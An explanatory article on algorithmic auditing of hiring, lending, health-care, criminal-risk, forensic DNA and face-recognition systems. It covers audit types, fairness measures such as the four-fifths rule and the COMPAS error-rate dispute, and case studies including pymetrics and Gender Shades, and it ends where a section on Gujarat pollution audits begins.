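# Algorithmic audits of corporate AI: how they are done, what they can show, and what they cost

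## What an algorithmic audit is

An algorithmic audit is a systematic check of an automated system against a stated claim or standard. The auditor finds out how the system behaves so that others can hold the people responsible for it to account. Auditors have examined systems that companies and public agencies use to pick job applicants for interview, screen tenants, approve mortgages and allocate medical care. An audit can take place before or after a system is released. In a post hoc audit, the auditor studies a released system's real decisions or its answers to test inputs.

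### Why companies' decision systems are opaque

People turned down by such a system can seldom find out why, partly because some systems are so complex. A clerk could follow the simpler ones by hand, such as a decision tree that sets the amount of a benefit payment. Others derive their rules from past cases. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives the example of a program that learns from old data what a desirable employee looks like and uses those patterns to assess new applicants. It is hard to explain how the program reaches a particular prediction, even to people inside the company.

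Publishing the code would not solve this. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) points out that no real program contains a line telling it to discriminate if the applicant is not white. When a formula has many variables, nobody can predict what it will do without running it on actual values, so harm may come from the combination of a program and its data. Reddit published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did.

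Most companies publish nothing of the kind and treat their algorithms as trade secrets. Secrecy can be legitimate, and Reddit itself withholds some of its code because spammers would exploit it. But secrecy also protects companies that rig their results. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system used by travel agents across the United States, and adjusted it to list American's flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to gain the extra market share. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded by requiring the owners of reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

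Audits are also harder because the company that uses a system to make decisions about people (the deployer) has often bought it from the company that built it (the vendor). An employer with a purchased hiring tool holds the applications and knows whom it hired, while the vendor holds the model and the data used to train it, so neither can give a full account alone. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that such tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. Because the information is split, an auditor may need the cooperation of more than one company to examine the whole system, as Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Auditing AI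 Behavior*.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

Social scientists worked out long ago how to study decisions whose reasons they could not see. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to gather evidence of discrimination. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, which required facts. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large-scale tests. Testers who differed in race but were similar in age, appearance and other respects went looking for homes, and researchers compared how landlords and agents treated them.

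But two testers always differ in more than race, and testers who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it. Researchers therefore increasingly used correspondence tests, sending employers invented résumés of equal merit and varying only the name or another cue. In the best-known example, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending four résumés to each employer. Résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

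In 2013 Latanya Sweeney used a similar comparison to test software. Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones, according to lecture slides from Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The following year Sandvig and colleagues proposed a programme of such studies, which they called algorithm audits.

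Sandvig and colleagues expected audits of algorithms to differ from the housing audits of the 1970s, in which researchers measured how common discrimination was among landlords in general. Someone auditing a search engine that has nearly the whole market is investigating one company, which is closer to investigative journalism or a prosecution than to a survey. They predicted organised corporate opposition, especially from companies that had done something wrong. They described five ways to proceed: read the code, ask users what they see, send the system automated queries, impersonate users with software, or recruit real people as testers. They thought the last was the most promising, partly because US computer-crime law seemed to threaten researchers who used scripts and fake accounts.

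The word has since spread well beyond experiments on discrimination, and Vecchione and colleagues complain that people now apply it to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, defines it fairly narrowly in Scheffler (2026), *Opening AI's black box*, as probing a system's outputs without direct access to its internals. *AI auditing*, by Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), also includes studies of training data but sets other conditions. The auditor must be separate from the engineers who built the system, examine a specific, identified target, and compare it with stated expectations for the sake of accountability. A general paper on fairness in machine learning does not qualify. These conditions matter more than the method, because an auditor who reads code and one who sends in fake résumés can both produce evidence about whether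 a company keeps its promises.

### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

In an internal audit, the company's own staff do the work. They usually have good access to the system and are well placed to get faults corrected, but the public rarely hears what they found. In 2018, however, the public learned that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

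In a commissioned audit, a company hires and pays an outside firm or researcher to audit it. The vendor pymetrics, which sells candidate-screening software, hired the researchers Wilson and Mislove, who examined its code and tested how the software handled deliberately biased data. HireVue, another such vendor, hired the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company.

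Independent auditors have no contract with the company and may be academics, journalists, campaigners or a regulator. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a commercial system that scored defendants on their risk of reoffending, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Independent auditors choose their own targets, but without legal backing they struggle to obtain information and risk retaliation from the company.

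The usual terms for these arrangements can be misleading. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) calls them first-party, second-party and third-party audits, as does *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European law. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses "third-party" for an ostensibly independent body hired to do the audit, which can include a firm paid by the company. It adds that the work of journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing.

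| Who does the audit | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Raji and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own staff (internal) | First-party | First-party | Internal |
| Outside firm that the company hires (commissioned) | Second-party | Often third-party | Internal |
| Academics or journalists with no contract (independent) | Third-party | External oversight, not conventionally an audit | External |

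Lawmakers and companies have added to the confusion. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes New York City's law on hiring software as requiring third-party audits, while Raji and colleagues cite it as an example of rules written with internal auditors in mind. The European Union's Digital Services Act calls for "independent auditors", but Birhane and colleagues classify them as internal because they work under contract to the platform. When pymetrics advertised its commissioned study as a third-party audit, many members of the research community behind the conference that had accepted the study objected in an open letter, because the company had paid for it and several pymetrics employees were co-authors. Readers learn little from the phrase "third-party audit" unless they also know who chose the auditor and who paid.

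### Evaluations, impact assessments and transparency reports

Developers test their products before release, and people sometimes call these tests audits too. Diakopoulos prefers "evaluation" or "assurance" when the product team does the testing itself. Outsiders can also audit a system before release, so timing alone does not distinguish an audit from an evaluation, but anyone who tests a product in advance has to guess how customers will use it. A dispute over Amazon's face-recognition software shows how much the results can depend on that guess. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through the software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not set the 99% confidence threshold that the company recommended for public-safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the default threshold of 80%, which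 customers were more likely to use. A test at 99% would have measured the software at a setting that many customers might never have used.

An impact assessment is broader than an audit and usually less independent, because the organisation that builds or uses the system typically writes it. It considers, in an open-ended way, how the system might affect people. An auditor checks whether the system meets a particular expectation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) says that an effective external audit must also end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on.

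Checking a company against its own goals can make it look better than it is, even when an outsider does the checking. According to the German Marshall Fund, Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period, including in cases about possible violations of federal wiretapping law.

A transparency report is information a company publishes about itself. An auditor may use it as a starting point, but the company chooses what to include, and publication alone does not oblige anyone to check it.

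### What accountability needs besides information

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens developed this definition while studying how the public can hold European Union officials to account, but it also applies well to companies. Openness alone is not enough for accountability, because information can be public without any forum examining it.

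Accountability requires a standard to judge by, a body that judges, and a consequence. An auditor measures a system against a standard but seldom has the authority to impose one, and the audit contributes information. Bovens describes the same division of labour in government, where audit offices can expose waste and recommend improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament has to put pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the agency.

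In Facebook's civil rights audit, the auditors had the information they needed, but they had no predetermined standard to apply, and nobody had the power to make Facebook act on what they found. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned the audit in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. It covered Facebook's policies more than its algorithms. The 89-page final report, published in July 2020, harshly criticized the company, especially for its decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them. Rashad Robinson, the president of the campaign group Color of Change, said the recommendations were only as good as the action Facebook took on them.

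Consequences need not be formal. Bovens counts bad publicity among them, and Raji and colleagues credit outside investigators of algorithms with prompting lawsuits, congressional hearings, voluntary moratoriums and product redesigns. But Birhane and colleagues, who collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 along with examples from journalists, regulators, law firms and others, concluded that only some audits lead to such consequences.

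### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Audits of hiring and lending systems often come down to simple arithmetic. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that the employer's software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women to an interview. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who advance, so the rate is 50% for men and 40% for women. From these two numbers an auditor can compute two measures of unequal treatment:

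- The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For the women it is 40 / 50 = 0.8.
- The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates, here 50 − 40 = 10 percentage points.

The two measures can diverge. If the software had advanced only 10 men and 8 women, the women's impact ratio would still be 0.8, but the gap would have shrunk to 2 points. Neither accounts for the applicants' qualifications.

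The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from 1978, is one way to interpret this ratio. Under the wording the EEOC (2024) applies, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above four-fifths generally does not. The women's ratio in the example is exactly four-fifths, or 0.80, and would have been 0.78 if one fewer woman had advanced.

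Under the rule, a difference smaller than the threshold may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger difference may not count if it is based on very few applicants. An employer can still defend a selection procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it measures something the job requires.

The rule may soon lose much of its official standing. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines that contain it, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The agency's published agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC says other federal agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Auditors could still compute an impact ratio, but they would have less official support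 for treating 0.8 as the threshold for concern.

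## Deciding what the audit tests and by what standard

The four-fifths rule specifies what to measure and how large a difference suggests a problem, but most audits have no such rule. Before collecting any data, someone has to decide which claim about the system to test, how much of the surrounding process to include, which groups to compare, which measure to use and what result would count as a failure. Two competent auditors who differ on any one of these choices can reach opposite conclusions from the same records.

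### The claim: predicting cost or predicting need

Many US health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the health system in the study automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment in a care programme and referred those above the 55th. The scores came from a model that predicted each patient's future cost, which the health system treated as a stand-in for illness.

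According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the researchers had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. They compared how ill Black and white patients with similar risk scores were. Among patients rated very high-risk, the Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than the white patients. The gap arose because the model was built to predict spending. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems had spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the model scored them too low.

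To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. In this simulation, Black patients' share of the people selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers tested models with other targets separately. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and chronic illness, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure, according to the business school Chicago Booth.

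An audit that only compared predicted bills with actual ones would have passed the original model. Even an auditor interested in health might have been reassured, because Obermeyer and colleagues found that cost looked like an effective proxy for illness by some measures of predictive accuracy. Selection rates would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the software was already selecting them at a higher rate than white patients. The bias showed up only when the researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

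Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They argue that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen the system's objective may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and which proxies stand in for the real goal. They also want auditors to ask who controls the system, who bears the consequences of its errors and who can contest its decisions. Some of these questions are political, and an auditor has no authority to settle them. But anyone can record that a model uses cost as a proxy for need, and in this case doing so would have shown which test to run.

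### The unit: model, product or decision process

The auditor also has to decide where the system begins and ends. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* gives the example of hiring software that displays candidates in pages of results, where recruiters are much more likely to contact the people on the first page. An auditor who examines only the model's scores would see almost no difference between the last candidate on page one and the first on page two, although their chances of an interview may be very different. An audit of the whole product would include the page layout, and an audit of the whole decision process would also include how recruiters use the results. This choice also affects what "selected" means when the auditor computes a selection rate, since a candidate may be invited to interview but never hired.

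A wider unit brings the audit closer to what happens to people but is harder to test. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that there are no good benchmarks for how people interpret and act on a model's output. If an audit of the whole hiring process finds a disparity, the vendor can blame the recruiters and the employer can blame the software.

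### The groups and the measure: the COMPAS dispute

The best-known disagreement over measures concerns COMPAS, a system from the vendor Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica investigated it in 2016 and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, because Northpointe's guide for practitioners described the score as a prediction of a new offence in that period. They treated every score above "low", meaning 5 or more, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

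ProPublica then compared the tool's error rates by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as risky (the false positive rate). Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk (the false negative rate). ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

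Northpointe replied by comparing the share of flagged defendants in each group who went on to reoffend. In ProPublica's own figures, this was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so being flagged by COMPAS meant roughly the same thing for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica defended COMPAS using a closely related measure, calibration, which requires that at every score from 1 to 10, people reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately met both conditions but failed ProPublica's. Vadlamani and colleagues show that an auditing tool confirmed both sides' claims, depending on which definition of fairness it was given.

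The choice of groups also affected what the audits could show. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. The same kind of comparison had cleared COMPAS on race, but here it was evidence of bias by sex. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants after comparing them with everyone else in ProPublica's data. In the health-care study, Obermeyer and colleagues put everyone who identified as Black in one group, including those who also identified with another group. They acknowledged that this prevented them from studying people who belong to more than one group.

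### Why the two measures conflict

Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by improving its code, unless its predictions became perfect, because the groups had different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 100 people whose base rates differ. In each group, it flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

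| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend (base rate) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 30 of 50 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend (vendor's measure) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders whom the tool flags (ProPublica's measure) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

The tool passes on the vendor's measure and fails on ProPublica's. To raise Group B's false positive rate to 40%, it would have to flag 28 of the 70 people who will not reoffend. Then 18 of the 46 people flagged in Group B (39%) would reoffend, and the tool would fail on the vendor's measure instead.

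Chouldechova expresses the relationship in one equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal PPV would have meant that the FPR, the FNR, or both differed between the groups.

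Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires prediction to be nearly perfect or the base rates to be nearly equal. The proof covers human judgement as well as software, so replacing the tool with a judge's own risk estimates would not remove the conflict.

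The mathematics does not determine which measure an auditor should prefer, and there are good arguments for each. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different things for different groups, a judge who knows this has an incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. But unequal error rates also matter, because people who would not reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher score.

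Considering what happens to the people who are flagged can help an auditor choose a standard. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the longer of two penalties and everyone else the shorter. Under this policy, the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the two penalties. With ProPublica's figures and a gap of ten months, these Black defendants would serve about two months more on average. The same calculation would not measure a harm if a high score brought extra support, as it does in some federal supervision programmes. In the health-care case, a high score brought help, and the people harmed were sick patients with low scores.

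The base rates depend on what the auditor counts. ProPublica counted arrests, which reflect police decisions as well as defendants' conduct. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, the measured base rates will differ even when the groups behave alike, and a tool can look well calibrated because its predictions match biased records.

A mistake in the data also affected the two measures differently. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people whom it had followed for less than two years, unless they had reoffended. That left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake did not change the false positive rates, since they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and it barely changed the false negative rates. But it lowered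 the share of flagged people who reoffended from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white ones. ProPublica's main finding still held, but the figures behind the defence offered by the vendor, Northpointe, changed considerably. Northpointe had used the same data in its reply and had also missed the error.

### The threshold for failure

One threshold in an audit of a scoring system is the score at which the system's users start treating someone differently. Some critics said ProPublica had set this too low and should have used a cut-off of 7. Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at that cut-off too. When ProPublica counted only the "high" category, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be falsely rated high risk, compared with about twice as likely at its original cut-off. Chouldechova adds that a cut-off this high misses many reoffenders,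 even though published estimates put the cost of missing one at between 2.6 and more than 15 times the cost of a false alarm.

The other threshold is the largest difference between groups that the auditor will accept. Treating 63% and 59% as equal assumes that four percentage points do not matter. Barenstein's correction widens the gap to six points, but whether either gap passes depends on the limit. An auditor who sets the limit after seeing the results can justify almost any verdict, which is one reason to write it down in advance.

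### Criterion audits

In a criterion audit, the auditor checks a system against a public list of criteria drawn from a law or standard. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes this method, modelled on financial auditing. Each criterion must be specific enough for the auditor to decide, from evidence the company can supply, whether the system meets it. The auditor first establishes what the system does, then reviews the company's documents and verifies them, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a finding on each criterion and issues a certificate with the overall result.

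The framework lists 14 criteria for New York City's law on hiring software. Eight cover the statistics, including defining the tool, describing the data and justifying what counts as a positive outcome. Three require the company to make someone accountable for the risk of bias, with real influence over changes to the product, and three require it to have assessed that risk. The law requires only the statistics. The framework's designers added the accountability and risk-assessment criteria because they thought an auditor could not judge the numbers without knowing how the company had produced them.

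The argument for fixed criteria is largely practical. A company may use dozens or hundreds of algorithms, and an auditor who has to invent a new test for each will get through very few. With a common list, the company's own staff can run the tests and the auditor can focus on checking them, which saves money. Readers can compare results across vendors and see what the auditor did not examine. A fixed list also makes it harder for a company to pick whichever fairness measure its product passes. The people who wrote the framework all work for BABL AI, a firm that sells these audits, so they have an interest in the method, but they are candid about its weaknesses.

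One weakness is that someone has to settle the disagreements over fairness before writing the list, and companies may try to influence the outcome. If the underlying law requires too little, auditors will check too little. If the law is too rigid, they may complete the list without learning whether the system harms anyone. Auditors who write their own lists can win clients by making the audits easy to pass.

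### DNA software that met the standard

A study of forensic software shows how far an audit can fall short while still complying with a standard. Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to assess whether a suspect's DNA could be part of a sample that may contain DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence supports the suspect being a contributor. According to its developers, 91 US laboratories use STRmix, one of the two leading products. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases, and in 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which sets requirements for these tests.

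In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treated the laboratories' tests as audits. They extracted each requirement from the standard, read the ambiguous ones as leniently as possible, and checked five public reports on STRmix against these requirements. The reports came from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland, and all five could count as compliant. The researchers then compared the reports with the standard's stated aims and found gaps at every stage, from choosing what to test to publishing the results.

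Some of the audits were too narrow because they did not test the analyst's part of the work. An analyst has to tell the program how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result. When the Florida and Maryland laboratories tested how well the program distinguished contributors from non-contributors, they gave it the true number, which analysts do not have in a real case. One of New York's audits used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of the 40 five-person samples.

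The laboratories also had no clear threshold for failure. ASB 018 defines validation as showing that a system meets "predetermined specifications", but it does not require laboratories to write any, only to "address" accuracy and related measures. Maryland's report described false negative rates of up to 16% as performance "as expected", without having specified what rate would be unacceptable. A New York report called false positives "not unexpected". None of the five laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any type of DNA sample, although a central purpose of the tests is to establish where the software stops being reliable.

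The defence can use those limits in court. Federal judges have excluded genotyping results because the samples fell outside the range that a laboratory's own tests had covered. If a laboratory sets no limits, the defence loses that argument. In one federal case, however, the court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the prosecution's evidence.

The study is limited because only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, three of the five reports predate the standard, and other assessors might read its requirements more strictly. The findings therefore show what the standard permits, but not how often laboratories take advantage of it. Still, the older reports suggest that a laboratory could comply without changing its practice.

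Jin and colleagues trace most of the gaps to the standard's use of vague verbs such as "address" and "consider" where it could have required particular steps. They suggest that it could require each laboratory to state, before testing, which samples it will analyse and what performance it would consider unacceptable, so that an outsider could check the results against those commitments. They do not think it needs to set one error rate for every laboratory. They also recommend involving defence lawyers and independent DNA experts in drafting, because laboratories that must follow a standard have an interest in keeping it flexible.

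## Choosing the auditor

Even under a stricter standard than the DNA laboratories had, an auditor would still have to choose the test cases, interpret the results and decide what to publish. How freely the auditor can do this depends on its relationship with the company.

| | Internal audit | Commissioned audit | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually the widest, including unreleased systems | Whatever the contract allows | Often only what customers or the public can see |
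| Choice of target and scope | The company decides | The company and the auditor negotiate | The auditor decides |
| Speed | Can start during development | Starts once both sides agree terms | Needs no permission, but collecting data can take long |
| Publication | The company decides | The contract decides | The auditor decides, at some legal risk |

### Internal audits

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out the best-known procedure for internal audits. They designed it for companies to follow before releasing a product. It has five stages, and each leaves documents behind:

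- In scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could harm. They write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its likely social effects.
- In mapping, they work out who is responsible for each part of the system and interview those people. They produce a map of the people involved, a record of the interviews and a first list of ways the system could fail.
- In artifact collection, they draw up a checklist of the documents that the engineers should have, and gather them. These include a datasheet, which explains where the training data came from, and a model card, which reports the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups.
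- In testing, they try to make the system fail, for example by giving it hostile or unusual inputs, and rank the risks they find by likelihood and severity.
- In reflection, they compare the results with the company's stated principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write a summary report.

The company can overrule its auditors at every stage. Managers decide which products to audit and how widely to draw the scope. During mapping and artifact collection, the auditors depend on their colleagues. If the engineers never wrote a datasheet, the auditors can only record that it is missing. Executives can dispute how serious a risk is, postpone a repair or keep the report private. After the last stage, they decide whether to launch the product.

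An internal audit therefore works only if executives are willing to hear bad news. In their 2022 paper on outside oversight, Raji and colleagues describe two companies where they were not. Google dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved central to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. These researchers were not following the 2020 procedure, but staff who did would depend just as much on their employer.

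Less obvious pressures also affect which problems auditors look for. Internal auditors tend to look for problems that worry customers or regulators, since those create legal risk. A company that sells software to police forces will pay attention to what the police want, although the people being policed may want something different. Auditors may also favour problems that are easy to measure. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of concentrating on fairness statistics while neglecting harder questions, such as whether the product works.

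Even so, internal auditors can get a fault fixed while the engineers are still building the system, before it makes a decision about anyone.

### A commissioned audit: pymetrics

The audit of pymetrics is a useful example of a commissioned audit because the auditors published so much about how they did it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the audit.

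pymetrics builds a separate model for each employer. Typically, 50 to 100 of the employer's best workers play a set of twelve computer games, and the model learns how their play differs from other people's. Job applicants then play the same games, and the model recommends those who play most like the successful employees. Before releasing a model, pymetrics runs it on a test group, usually of more than 10,000 earlier players who have reported their sex and race. The company promised that every model it released would satisfy the four-fifths rule on this group.

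The auditors, from Northeastern University, checked whether pymetrics kept that promise. They read the code and found that it calculated the impact ratio correctly for seven groups, two by sex and five by race or ethnicity. The models did not use demographic data. The auditors then played the part of a dishonest employer and supplied manipulated data about its workers. They could not get a biased model past the test, because the software either removed the bias or stopped.

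The auditors found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the test and uploading an unchecked model. The company relied on people to catch this. Each data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second data scientist had to review the work before release. The auditors considered this reasonable protection against carelessness and sabotage.

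Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule or of the groups to compare, and not to examine combinations such as Black men or Asian women. As computer scientists, they did not feel able to judge whether the games measured anything relevant to the job. They also did not audit the annual checks that pymetrics ran on models already in use. The pass meant that pymetrics was running the test it said it was, but not that the games picked good employees or that real applicants would get the same results as the test group.

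According to Classet, another hiring-software company, a Stanford-led team later analysed 4.1 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to roles where the tool selected Black applicants at a rate low enough to prompt scrutiny under federal rules. Pymetrics's own audits had averaged all the jobs together and shown no bias, but the problem appeared in roughly one in ten roles. These findings do not contradict the Northeastern audit, which covered the tests before release, but they show how much an audit can miss when the auditors and the company agree to leave out the results for real applicants.

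### How the pymetrics auditors protected their independence

pymetrics paid for the audit. The auditors had considered working for free, but worried that this would set a precedent under which only people with other sources of money could audit anything. They were also uneasy about asking graduate students to do skilled work unpaid. They accepted the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold payment over a bad result.

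The contract gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly. After that, they could publish even unfavourable findings. pymetrics could review their drafts, but the auditors had the final say. They did not tell the company which tests they planned, and they kept their questions deliberately vague when they needed technical help. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson posted the contract, the budget, a lightly redacted final report and an agreement not to work for any of pymetrics' competitors.

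These precautions made it hard for pymetrics to influence the findings, but the company had already helped to choose the questions, and it also supplied the evidence. The auditors received material from seven completed projects, five of which pymetrics had drawn at random. They assumed that it had done so honestly, and watched a live demonstration to confirm that the code matched what the company used. A vendor that expects to fail has little reason to invite auditors, so voluntary audits, taken together, will probably make the industry look better than it is.

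### Audit washing

Critics call it audit washing when a company uses an audit to appear more accountable than the audit justifies. Even if the audit is sound, the company may describe it as broader than it was or publicise only the parts that suit it. Raji and colleagues say this can happen with audits by hired consultants when the client controls publication, and cite conflicting accounts of ORCAA's work for HireVue.

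A company can choose an auditor without paying it. The face-recognition company Clearview AI advertised that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under the accuracy test that the ACLU had devised. The claim did not address the main complaint against the company, which was about how it had obtained its face data. That complaint had led to legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union.

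Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* looked at the early audits of hiring software and proposed specific standards for what counts as an audit, with a regulator to enforce them. Such standards would at least stop a company from using the word "audit" for both a review of its documents and a test of its software.

### An independent audit: Gender Shades

The best evidence that independent auditors can change a product without the company's cooperation comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and classified the faces by gender and skin tone. The only access they needed was the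 ability to submit pictures and read the answers.

No product was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but two of the three were wrong more than a third of the time for darker-skinned women. Each product classified about nine in ten faces correctly overall, which had hidden this difference.

Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) repeated the test after the companies had released new versions. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

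| Product | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not included | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not included | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved a great deal, while the two added in the follow-up had error rates close to those the others had started with. This suggests that being named publicly led to the improvement, although five companies are too few to prove it and they weren't a random sample. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so a company could have improved on faces like these without improving as much on others. Lower error rates also don't show whether anyone should use such software.

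*Gender Shades* also influenced government testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had far better resources than the *Gender Shades* researchers and had regularly tested face-recognition software for years, but according to Raji and colleagues it had not measured differences between demographic groups before the paper appeared. When it did, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men.

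### A trial of who pays: pollution audits in Gujarat

Many people object that whoever pays for an audit shapes its findings. The pymetrics contract was an attempt to address this objection, but one careful contract can't show how paid auditors usually behave. An experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, tested the objection directly.

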